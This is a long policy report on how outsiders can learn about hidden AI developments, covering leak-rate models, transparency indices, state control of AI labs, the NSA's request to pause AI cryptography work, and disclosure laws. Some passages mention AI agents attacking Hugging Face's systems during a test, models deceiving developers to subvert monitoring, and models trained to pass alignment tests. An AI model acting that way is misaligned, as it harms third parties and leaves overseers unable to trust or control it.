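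A smaller problem is that the formula uses φ as a rate, when φ is already the chance that at least one person exposes the secret within a year. As a result, the calculated chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed 63%, however many people know. Using φ directly gives the large team at the FBI rate a 71% chance of exposure in that year, and a year's silence then lowers the estimate to 7% instead of 11%.

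The leak rates are a bigger weakness. They come from only three cases, and one rate is about 60 times as high as the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. That was cautious for his purpose, since a low rate makes conspiracies look easier to keep secret. An examiner who wants to treat silence as reassuring should also use the lowest rate, at which silence offers almost no reassurance.

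Hagen objects that all three cases are secrets that failed. Nobody can count the ones that lasted, so the true leak rate may be much lower. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions, although most employees would have known nothing. Counting them makes the estimated rate too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate for each person who knew would be 100 times higher, about 4 per 10,000. An examiner who applies Grimes's lowest rate to a small, fully informed team will therefore underestimate the chance of a leak, perhaps by a lot.

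Hagen's other main objection is that the model treats any leak as the end of the secret, which the experience of Klein, Drake and Binney contradicts. For an examiner, s should be the chance that credible evidence would have reached the public, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody talked.

### A secret that lasted until 1997

British intelligence kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for almost 28 years. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Secure internet payments depend on it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal report in January 1970 that such a system was possible. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits his colleague Clifford Cocks with the first workable method, in November 1973. Malcolm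 Williamson later found others.

The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. In 1977, others published a method very like Cocks's. GCHQ said nothing about having been first until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

There had been hints in the meantime. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, claimed his own agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Diffie heard about this in the early 1980s and tracked Ellis down. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, the two were drinking cider in a Cheltenham pub when Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent the technique. Ellis replied, "that is what you did." Diffie had guessed correctly but could not prove it, and Ellis wrote afterwards that people like Diffie "have no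 magic powers to get information unless we give it".

GCHQ's technique stayed secret only until outsiders invented it independently, about six years after Ellis's report, but the fact that GCHQ had it first stayed secret for another 21 years. If an AI company hides a new training method, a rival may well discover it too, and then everyone will know that the method works. They still won't know which company had it first or what that company did with it in the meantime.

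The long silence is consistent with Grimes's formula. If 100 people knew, the formula gives a chance of exposure over the whole period of about 1% at the PRISM rate and 49% at the FBI rate. This is also a single case, and people remember it because the secret lasted. GCHQ's staff kept secrets for a living and were bound by secrecy laws, while researchers at AI companies change employers and gossip with friends at rival firms. An AI company would probably find it harder to keep a secret for decades, but it might need to keep one only for months.

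GCHQ's disclosure also left some doubt. Campbell reports that the agency's cryptography branch published electronic copies of the papers but would not provide the originals, so historians could not rule out later changes. Diffie and other leading cryptographers accepted the substance of the claim. An AI company that describes an old secret will raise the same doubt, which dated original records would help to resolve.

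### When silence is informative

Silence is most informative when many people would have known about something for a long time and some of them are clearly willing to talk. The Axios report's sources, for example, were willing to say that internal models frightened them, yet Mills wrote that those models had not crossed the threshold of far surpassing people in virtually every field. If thousands of employees had spent a year using a model that had crossed it, at least one of these sources would probably have said so. Their silence about such a model is much better evidence than silence from a company whose staff never speak to reporters, although the sources could still have missed a model known only to a small team.

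By contrast, if a team of 20 found a better training method last month, outsiders should expect to hear nothing. Even if such a discovery had a 5% chance of surfacing by now, silence would lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that it happened from 20% to only 19%. The same goes for an agent incident that a few on-call staff handled overnight and that harmed nobody outside the company.

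Silence is more informative when a hidden programme would leave traces outside the company, because employees are then not the only people who could reveal it. Builders might expose a programme that needed a new data centre, clients one that needed outside customers, and victims one that attacked other people's computers. An examiner should check that somebody is looking for such traces before treating their absence as reassuring.

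It helps to estimate s before searching for evidence, and to write down who would have known, for how long, and what proof they could safely have shown. People who estimate s after finding silence tend to choose a value that supports what they already believed. If reasonable values of s run from 10% to 90%, as they often will, an initial estimate of 20% could fall to anywhere between 2% and 18%, and an examiner should report that range.

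## Judging how growing secrecy or state control would change what can be seen

A secret lasts longer when fewer people know it and when they have more to lose by talking. AI companies can create those conditions by sharing less, and a government can by taking more control of the companies' work. There is some evidence that both are happening.

### Whether companies are disclosing less

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that track AI companies' openness over several years. Academic researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model (such as training data and computing), the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers separately score each indicator, and the company can contest the result. The table draws on the third and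 latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, and the researchers' searches for the other six | 41 |

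These averages make transparency look more volatile than it probably was. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to write reports, in which they gave new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For 2025 the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been

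(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 = 49.2.

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. (The comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 average includes companies missing from the 2025 edition.)

Other evidence of growing secrecy does not depend on the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% of those contacted in 2025 did. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had shared before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Frontier developers say very little about what goes into building their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing it.

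The index cannot show whether companies are hiding more unreleased models, because it scores only models that are already out. A company could raise its score by describing its public model better while keeping its best one secret.

### Research that companies hold back

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly through a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One person told the newspaper that the lab had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

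That denial is hard to check. Outsiders learn about unpublished safety research mostly from the people who wrote it, so they can't tell what share of the work companies withhold or whether that share is rising. Companies can also have good reasons not to publish a paper, such as errors in it.

In other respects companies have become more open. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that companies met, on average, 62% of its indicators on capabilities but 24% of those on risks. Frontier developers now publish risk reports of 200 pages or more. Anthropic has released scores for models that nobody outside the company can use, and METR has studied internal data that no outsider would have seen in 2023.

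Overall, companies now disclose less about how they build models but more about what might go wrong with them. It is less clear whether outsiders are better informed, because there is also much more to know. In 2023, a system card could leave out how the company used the model internally without omitting much. Now AI agents write most of the code at some companies, so a longer card can still cover a smaller share of the relevant facts.

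### Six degrees of government control

Nationalization means state ownership or direct state control of AI development. People sometimes also use the word for several weaker ways governments can control a company. The table lists the likely effects of each form of control in the United States, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Press | Leakers | Independent researchers | Information requests | Legislators |
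|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Gains award notices and court filings | Risk prison only for classified facts | Keep customer access | Reach contracts, with redactions | Can audit the spending |
| Mandatory testing | Gains results if the law requires publication | Gain an official they can tell | May gain test results | Reach test reports, minus trade secrets | Can question the testers |
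| Classified findings | Relies on hints and leaks | Risk prison | Need clearances to check anything | Mostly fail | Can read them if cleared |
| Compulsory orders | Gains if the order is public | Risk prison if the order is classified | Can lose a model overnight | Can seek the order | Can question the agency that issued it |
| Government-led consortium | Loses rival companies as sources | Face vetting, and prison for classified facts | Need an invitation | Reach the government's copies | Control the budget |
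| Ownership | Depends mainly on official announcements | Face vetting, and prison for classified facts | Need an invitation | Reach the lab's own files, with many exemptions | Control the budget and can order audits |

Classification would affect leakers most. Today, an employee who tells a reporter about an unreleased model risks being sued and losing their career. Under the Espionage Act, someone who leaks national defence information risks up to ten years in prison on each count, and courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for sending one classified report to a news site.

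The leak formula from Grimes's work on conspiracies gives a rough estimate of how tighter secrecy would affect leaks. At the rate estimated from OpenAI's 2023 hack, a secret known to 5,000 employees has a 63% chance of coming out within a year. If the government confined it to 300 people, the chance would fall to 32%. If those people also leaked only as often as the staff who knew about PRISM (about 4 per 10,000 a year, assuming 300 knew), it would fall to 11%. Each rate comes from a single case, so the direction of the change is much more reliable than the figures.

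Many researchers would lose access because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, and many of the people best able to check a result in AI or mathematics are not American. Researchers who do get clearances can give the government better advice, but they usually have to submit later writing on the subject for official review, so they often cannot tell the public what was wrong with the government's evidence.

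A consortium or a single state-owned lab would also remove competition between companies, which gives outsiders information. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Customers can compare rival models, and companies complain about one another to reporters. Nobody outside a merged project would have both comparable knowledge and a motive to contradict it.

Government-led projects can be open. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, bars it from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A consortium set up to run safety tests could adopt similar rules, but one set up to stay ahead of China almost certainly would not.

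### Who has proposed more control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of state control in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. He expected the companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, rather than be seized outright, and its core researchers to move to a secure facility. No such project is publicly known as of December 2026, but his forecast still has time to come true.

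In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would also require the department to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The America First Policy Institute has suggested mandatory testing against a classified benchmark, with the findings also classified.

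Opponents object for different reasons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that a US Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rivals to sabotage it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought were more worried about the concentration of power at home. In December 2024 they tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI efforts into one project would be a mistake, partly because several projects can check one another.

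These proposals were mostly about laws and institutions that did not yet exist. The most important test so far came from requests the government made in private.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the discussions stayed secret for months.

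The secret then came out in about a week. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography, and The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work at the NSA's request. A later Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Google had paused as well and that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. Under these rules, people in the industry who did sensitive cryptographic work would need government clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on what they could ask models to do.

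Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). But the companies named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

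The statement does not mention a pause. Reuters' sources said all three companies had stopped, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. Both accounts could be right if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing what their models could do. An outsider would need the NSA's request and the companies' research logs to find out.

Official statements did not make the danger much clearer. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the attacks are still impractical but could become practical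 while today's secrets still matter. The companies' behaviour fits that reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that would make little sense if they thought the weaknesses were trivial.

Outsiders could establish far more about another set of findings Anthropic released the same week, on lattice cryptography. This kind of cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and underlies much post-quantum encryption. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), Anthropic first showed the work privately to several cryptographers, then published it. An outside group of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment. The group found no practical break of deployed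 standards, because Anthropic's attack would take more computation than known attacks.

That process kept the work confidential for a few weeks and still let anyone check the result. The same process might have been reckless for the other findings, if publishing the mathematics would give attackers a working method. But readers have to rely on the companies and officials for that judgement too. Partial secrecy also caused alarm, according to Knodel. When the review group's website appeared before its analysis, people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

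*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, distinguishes delaying publication from slowing research. Goldwasser welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. People come to trust a system when it survives open attempts to break it, so less research would leave defenders less sure which systems are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the view is also common among academic cryptographers.

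Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, which was odd because both companies were happy with a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more supportive of the government in a podcast the next day. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "nationalising" this research would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The same objection applies to the rules under discussion, though they would fall well short of nationalization. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese labs were pursuing the same mathematics, a two-month halt would use up about two thirds of that lead. The pause could still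 be worthwhile if it kept a finding from being stolen, because a thief could get it in less than 90 days.

VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He likens the process to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them or say what legal power officials used. Executive Order 14409 states that its testing framework involves no mandatory licensing. If officials are rejecting models anyway, they may be relying on companies' wish to stay on good terms with them.

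Informal pressure of this kind can be harder to see than a much stronger legal power. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 was obvious to every customer who lost access to the model. A private request leaves no order to challenge in court, and if the company agrees, neither side has much reason to mention it. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's new proposals would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Those details may matter to outsiders almost as much as the content of the rules.

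### What earlier secrecy did to outsiders

During the Second World War, the US government kept the atomic bomb out of the news mostly through voluntary censorship. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Thousands of people learned from the list which subjects were sensitive. Some stories still got through, including a Cleveland newspaper's account in March 1944 of a mysterious government city in New Mexico. But most editors complied, and the public knew almost nothing about the project before Hiroshima.

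Secrecy worked less well against foreign governments. Soviet spies were inside the project. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. If AI companies' papers on cryptography suddenly stopped appearing, foreign experts could likewise infer that the research had become secret, while the general public noticed nothing.

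Congress knew little more about the Manhattan Project than the press did. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about one of the project's plants in 1943, the secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. He got a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945. A few congressional leaders had learned of the bomb in 1944 because the project needed their help to hide its funding.

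The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy permanent. It defined a category called "restricted data", which covered information on making atomic weapons and producing their nuclear material, no matter who had produced the information. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A similar law for AI could make a university researcher's discovery secret before anyone in government had seen it. Reuters' sources described a milder version, in which foreign cryptographers at American companies could lose access to their own work.

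The rule reached court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the article was still restricted data, and a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, containing much of the same information. The magazine published the article in November, about eight months after the first court order.

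The higher courts never ruled on whether such a ban was constitutional, so the case offers little legal certainty to anyone who wants to publish secret facts about AI. But it suggests that bans work poorly once several outsiders can independently reach the same answer. Outsiders could probably do that for a mathematical weakness, which anyone with a good enough model can look for, but they are much less likely to work out the contents of an internal log.

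The closest precedent for the NSA's current plans is its own review of cryptography papers. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, while remaining free to ignore its objections. This arrangement preserved open research better than the compulsory controls some officials had wanted would have, but it depended on everyone cooperating. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on Usenet, an early internet forum.

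The US government has also used compulsory powers to restrict research that was already public. In January 1987 the US patent office put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity online. Three scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute had invented the method, building on earlier work by Goldwasser and others, and had presented it publicly. Officials soon withdrew the order.

These precedents suggest that secrecy lasts longest when the government controls a scarce resource or a small group of people. In the 1940s it controlled nearly all the enriched uranium and employed most of the relevant experts. Frontier AI resembles uranium in that training a leading model takes enormous data centres, but it resembles cryptography in that the ideas fit in a paper and researchers carry them to new jobs. State control would therefore probably keep what a project was doing with its models secret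 for longer than the methods behind them.

### Inspectors, auditors and cleared committees

State control could also expose AI developers to scrutiny that private companies now escape. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who can demand documents and interview staff. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress, and intelligence committees can question officials in secret. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to give a comparable body access to its files on demand.

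The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of restricted data, also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. It required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Anthropic was free to refuse the British MPs who wanted METR's unredacted report. A state-owned lab under a law like the 1946 Act would have no right to refuse its own country's committee on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

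Legislators cleared to see secret records have sometimes discovered a great deal. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's detention and interrogation programme. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the CIA had said about the programme's value. No outside review of an AI company has had nearly that much access.

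The Senate investigation also shows how hard such work is. It took more than five years, the full report is still classified, and the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers Senate staff were using. An AI model would be obsolete long before a similar inquiry finished.

Cleared overseers may also know that the public believes something false and be unable to correct it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was untrue, but the public learned the truth only from Edward Snowden's leaks three months later. METR's confidentiality rules put its staff in a similar position, though by speaking out they would risk a lawsuit, a much lighter penalty than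 Wyden risked.

Oversight can also fail inside the secret system. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working with the atomic programme injected plutonium into 18 patients. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents on human experiments should be secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The joint committee had a right to information by then, but this did not stop officials from hiding an embarrassment. Inspectors general also depend on the president's tolerance, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

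Still, this oversight should be compared with what outsiders can do now, which for many questions is very little. If a company refuses to tell anyone how its models behave internally, giving 18 legislators the answer is an improvement, even if they can't repeat it. The benefit is greatest when the overseers belong to different parties, have technical staff, and are required by law to publish some of what they find. Without those conditions, state control could leave outsiders no more able to check the government than they were to check the company.

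### Who would see more and who would see less

Mandatory testing with published results would narrow the most gaps for the most people. Officials would learn the capabilities of unreleased models, the public would no longer have to rely entirely on companies' own tests, and ordinary researchers would keep the access they have as customers. If the results were classified instead, officials would gain almost as much, but the public could know less than it does now, because companies could no longer discuss some findings they now disclose voluntarily.

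Outsiders' access to information would become much more unequal under a consortium or state ownership. The president, senior officials and some cleared legislators would probably learn more about unreleased models and internal use than they do today, while journalists, foreign governments and most researchers would learn less. The loss could be severe for allied countries. British ministers can now ask an American company for access, and AISI often gets it, but a US national project would share its models only on terms set by the US government.

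Most security incidents would become harder to follow. Break-ins at the lab and failures contained within its network would be state secrets, and staff who reported them publicly could go to prison. Victims elsewhere would still notice some attacks. Hugging Face could have announced the July break-in no matter who owned the attacking agents. But a classified project might never have admitted responsibility, which could have left Hugging Face guessing whether the attacker was a criminal or its own government.

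The gap in what outsiders can see of government work would probably widen the most. A private supplier can refuse a use and take the dispute to court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. If the government owned the developer, no private supplier could object, and officials would handle disagreements over autonomous weapons or surveillance internally.

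## Deciding what should be disclosed, and to whom

Governments can make frontier developers disclose more without taking control of them, and to some extent already do. The table lists the main duties in the United States and the European Union. Its entries for the two state laws and the EU draw mostly on Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU code binds only the companies that sign it.

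| Rule | What the company reports | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its framework for managing catastrophic risk | After a yearly review, and within 30 days of a material change | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report on a new frontier model | Before the company makes the model available to others | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
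| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same office, which may inform legislators and other officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same documents, plus a registration | Incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | Everyone for the framework and transparency reports; a state office for the rest |
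| EU code of practice | A high-level safety and security framework | When the company adopts or changes it | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | A detailed report on each model | When the model goes on the market, and after material changes | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and national authorities |
| US securities law | Finances, main business risks and important contracts | Every quarter and every year | Everyone |
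| US securities law | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Within four business days of deciding that they matter | Everyone |

Much of what officials receive never reaches the public. California exempts the quarterly summaries and the incident reports from its public-records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to get them. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the report will combine the details and omit the companies' names.

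Anyone can read securities filings, but Anthropic's have been available only since it prepared to list its shares. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) describes what the company disclosed on 2 November. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Readers can learn more from that figure than from a system card about how much computing Anthropic expects to need.

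A filing covers what a reasonable investor would consider important, which leaves out most of what a safety examiner wants. The company does not have to report the scores of its unreleased models or the share of its computing that goes to AI agents working on their successors. An incident involving an agent may also be too small to require disclosure. If Anthropic paid a victim $10 million, for example, that would be 0.06% of one quarter's revenue. Still, misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and government penalties, so an examiner should give a statement about AI more weight in a filing than in a blog post.

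### Where internal use falls outside the rules

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California and New York both tried to do this with laws that require large developers to explain how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But Kwon and Casper found that both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish the transparency report when outsiders get the model. Only officials receive the summaries about internal use.

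Companies must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much work depends on it. A company that sees internal use as part of ongoing research could argue that this use is not yet extensive.

Whether disclosure is required can also depend on how much computation went into training the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. If he was counting all the later training, California's transparency reports were optional for most of the company's new models that year. Anthropic published system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company could stop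 publishing them.

Quarterly reports also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools during February. By March it may be substantially more capable, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report. The delay matters more as progress speeds up. At the recent rate of 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points in three months, which is more than the average gap between its internal and public models in 2026.

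In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide to internal-use reports, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue that this is safe. They designed the format to meet California, New York and EU requirements at once, which should weaken the complaint that such reports waste safety staff's time. The guide also divides the contents by audience. Indicators of insider threats, such as how easily an employee could misuse a model, would mainly go to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help an insider.

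The EU's AI Act reaches further than the state laws in one respect, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use" in the EU. Kwon and Casper think that most internal uses would count, since staff normally connect a model to tools, which makes it a system. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover work on commercial models. But the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, European officials mostly see the high-level framework and reports of serious incidents.

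Incident reporting also has gaps. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

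All these duties depend on a company describing itself accurately, and neither state law provides an independent check. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would go further by letting officials demand a developer's code and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it. New York's register will identify which companies to ask, but not what models they have.

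### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a notable change for the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors promised in July to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

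The July version of FRONTIER called for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from developers, with heavier duties for larger companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

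SAFE AI would probably do the most for outside scrutiny, because its evaluators could watch models that the company never intends to release. If a company needs approval only for release, that approval comes after months of internal use, and a company that never releases its best model would not need to apply. All three proposals will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

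The White House may act first. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That is enough time to sign a contract, but METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic.

Companies have both commented and lobbied on these rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed considerably tougher principles, including a government power to block both releases and internal use. The company may have changed its mind. Either way, an examiner should read the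 text a company gives to lawmakers as well as the chief executive's essays.

### Why companies want to withhold information

Companies and officials have four main reasons for opposing wider disclosure, and all four have some force.

The first risk is theft. A stolen model works for the thief immediately, without the safeguards its developer would have added before release. If a company announces that it has an unreleased model far ahead of anything on sale, foreign intelligence services learn that it is worth a major operation. If the company also describes which staff can access the weights and how its monitoring works, it helps them plan the theft.

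Disclosure can also help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for refusing the British MPs. A company that wants AI to slow down can make this argument sincerely. If it published a cheap way to double the speed of research, every competitor, including careless ones, could soon work at the same speed.

Dangerous technical details, such as a working jailbreak or a method of breaking encryption, are the easiest case, because few people who want more transparency would publish them.

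METR has raised the concern that a duty to disclose risks can discourage companies from looking for them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed training its next model. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price the week before Amodei announced this. If the law required a public notice for every issue, a finance department worried about the share price might prefer a smaller search next time, which would let managers avoid learning about problems without having to lie.

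Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation that a pilot reports within ten days. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own problems, and could require a minimum amount of searching so that a company gains nothing by not looking. Confidential reporting would work less well for a handful of AI companies than for thousands of pilots, because readers could often guess which company had made a mistake.

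These arguments for secrecy mostly support withholding details. They don't justify withholding those details from everyone, and they are weaker for withholding a date, a rough range or a count of serious incidents. Who receives the information therefore matters about as much as which facts are disclosed.

### Publishing to everyone

The simplest option is a short standard form that every frontier developer must post online. It could give the date when staff began using each new best model, the model's score on an agreed index, the safeguards on the internal version and the number of incidents at each severity level. The four low-cost disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend would fit on the same page. Outsiders could then track the gap between public and internal models without relying on a company to publish a chart voluntarily, and would learn something about internal use.

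Strangers can check one another's work only if it is published. Cotra thinks this is essential because the science of loss-of-control risk is young. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. If experts disagree about how to interpret evidence, the evidence itself is more useful than a single evaluator's verdict.

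Rivals and foreign governments can read whatever the public can read, and nobody can take it back. The form could limit the damage by using ranges and a delay. A company might report after 60 days that its internal model was five to ten points ahead of its public one, without giving scores on individual tests. Anthropic let METR publish index scores for its internal models in November 2026 and published newer scores itself in December. No law required either disclosure, so the company evidently thought the harm was tolerable.

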